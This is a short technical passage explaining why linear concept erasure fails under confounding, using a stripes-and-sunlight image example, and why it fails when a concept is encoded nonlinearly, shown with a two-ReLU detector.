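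Confounding causes a similar failure even with unlimited data. In the earlier example where sunlight is 30 percentage points more common in the concept population, the difference of means is 16.7° from v. Projecting out this difference makes the labels linearly unpredictable in that population, because the remaining effects of stripes and sunlight cancel on average. In new pictures where stripes and sunlight are unrelated, these effects no longer cancel, and the shift from stripes is still 29% of its original length.

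Linear erasure also doesn't stop a network from using a concept nonlinearly. Suppose a unit outputs +1 for half of the striped pictures, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all other pictures. Its mean is zero in both groups, and no linear predictor beats a constant guess. The next layer can still detect stripes perfectly by adding the outputs of two ReLU units, one that responds to +1 and one that responds to −1.
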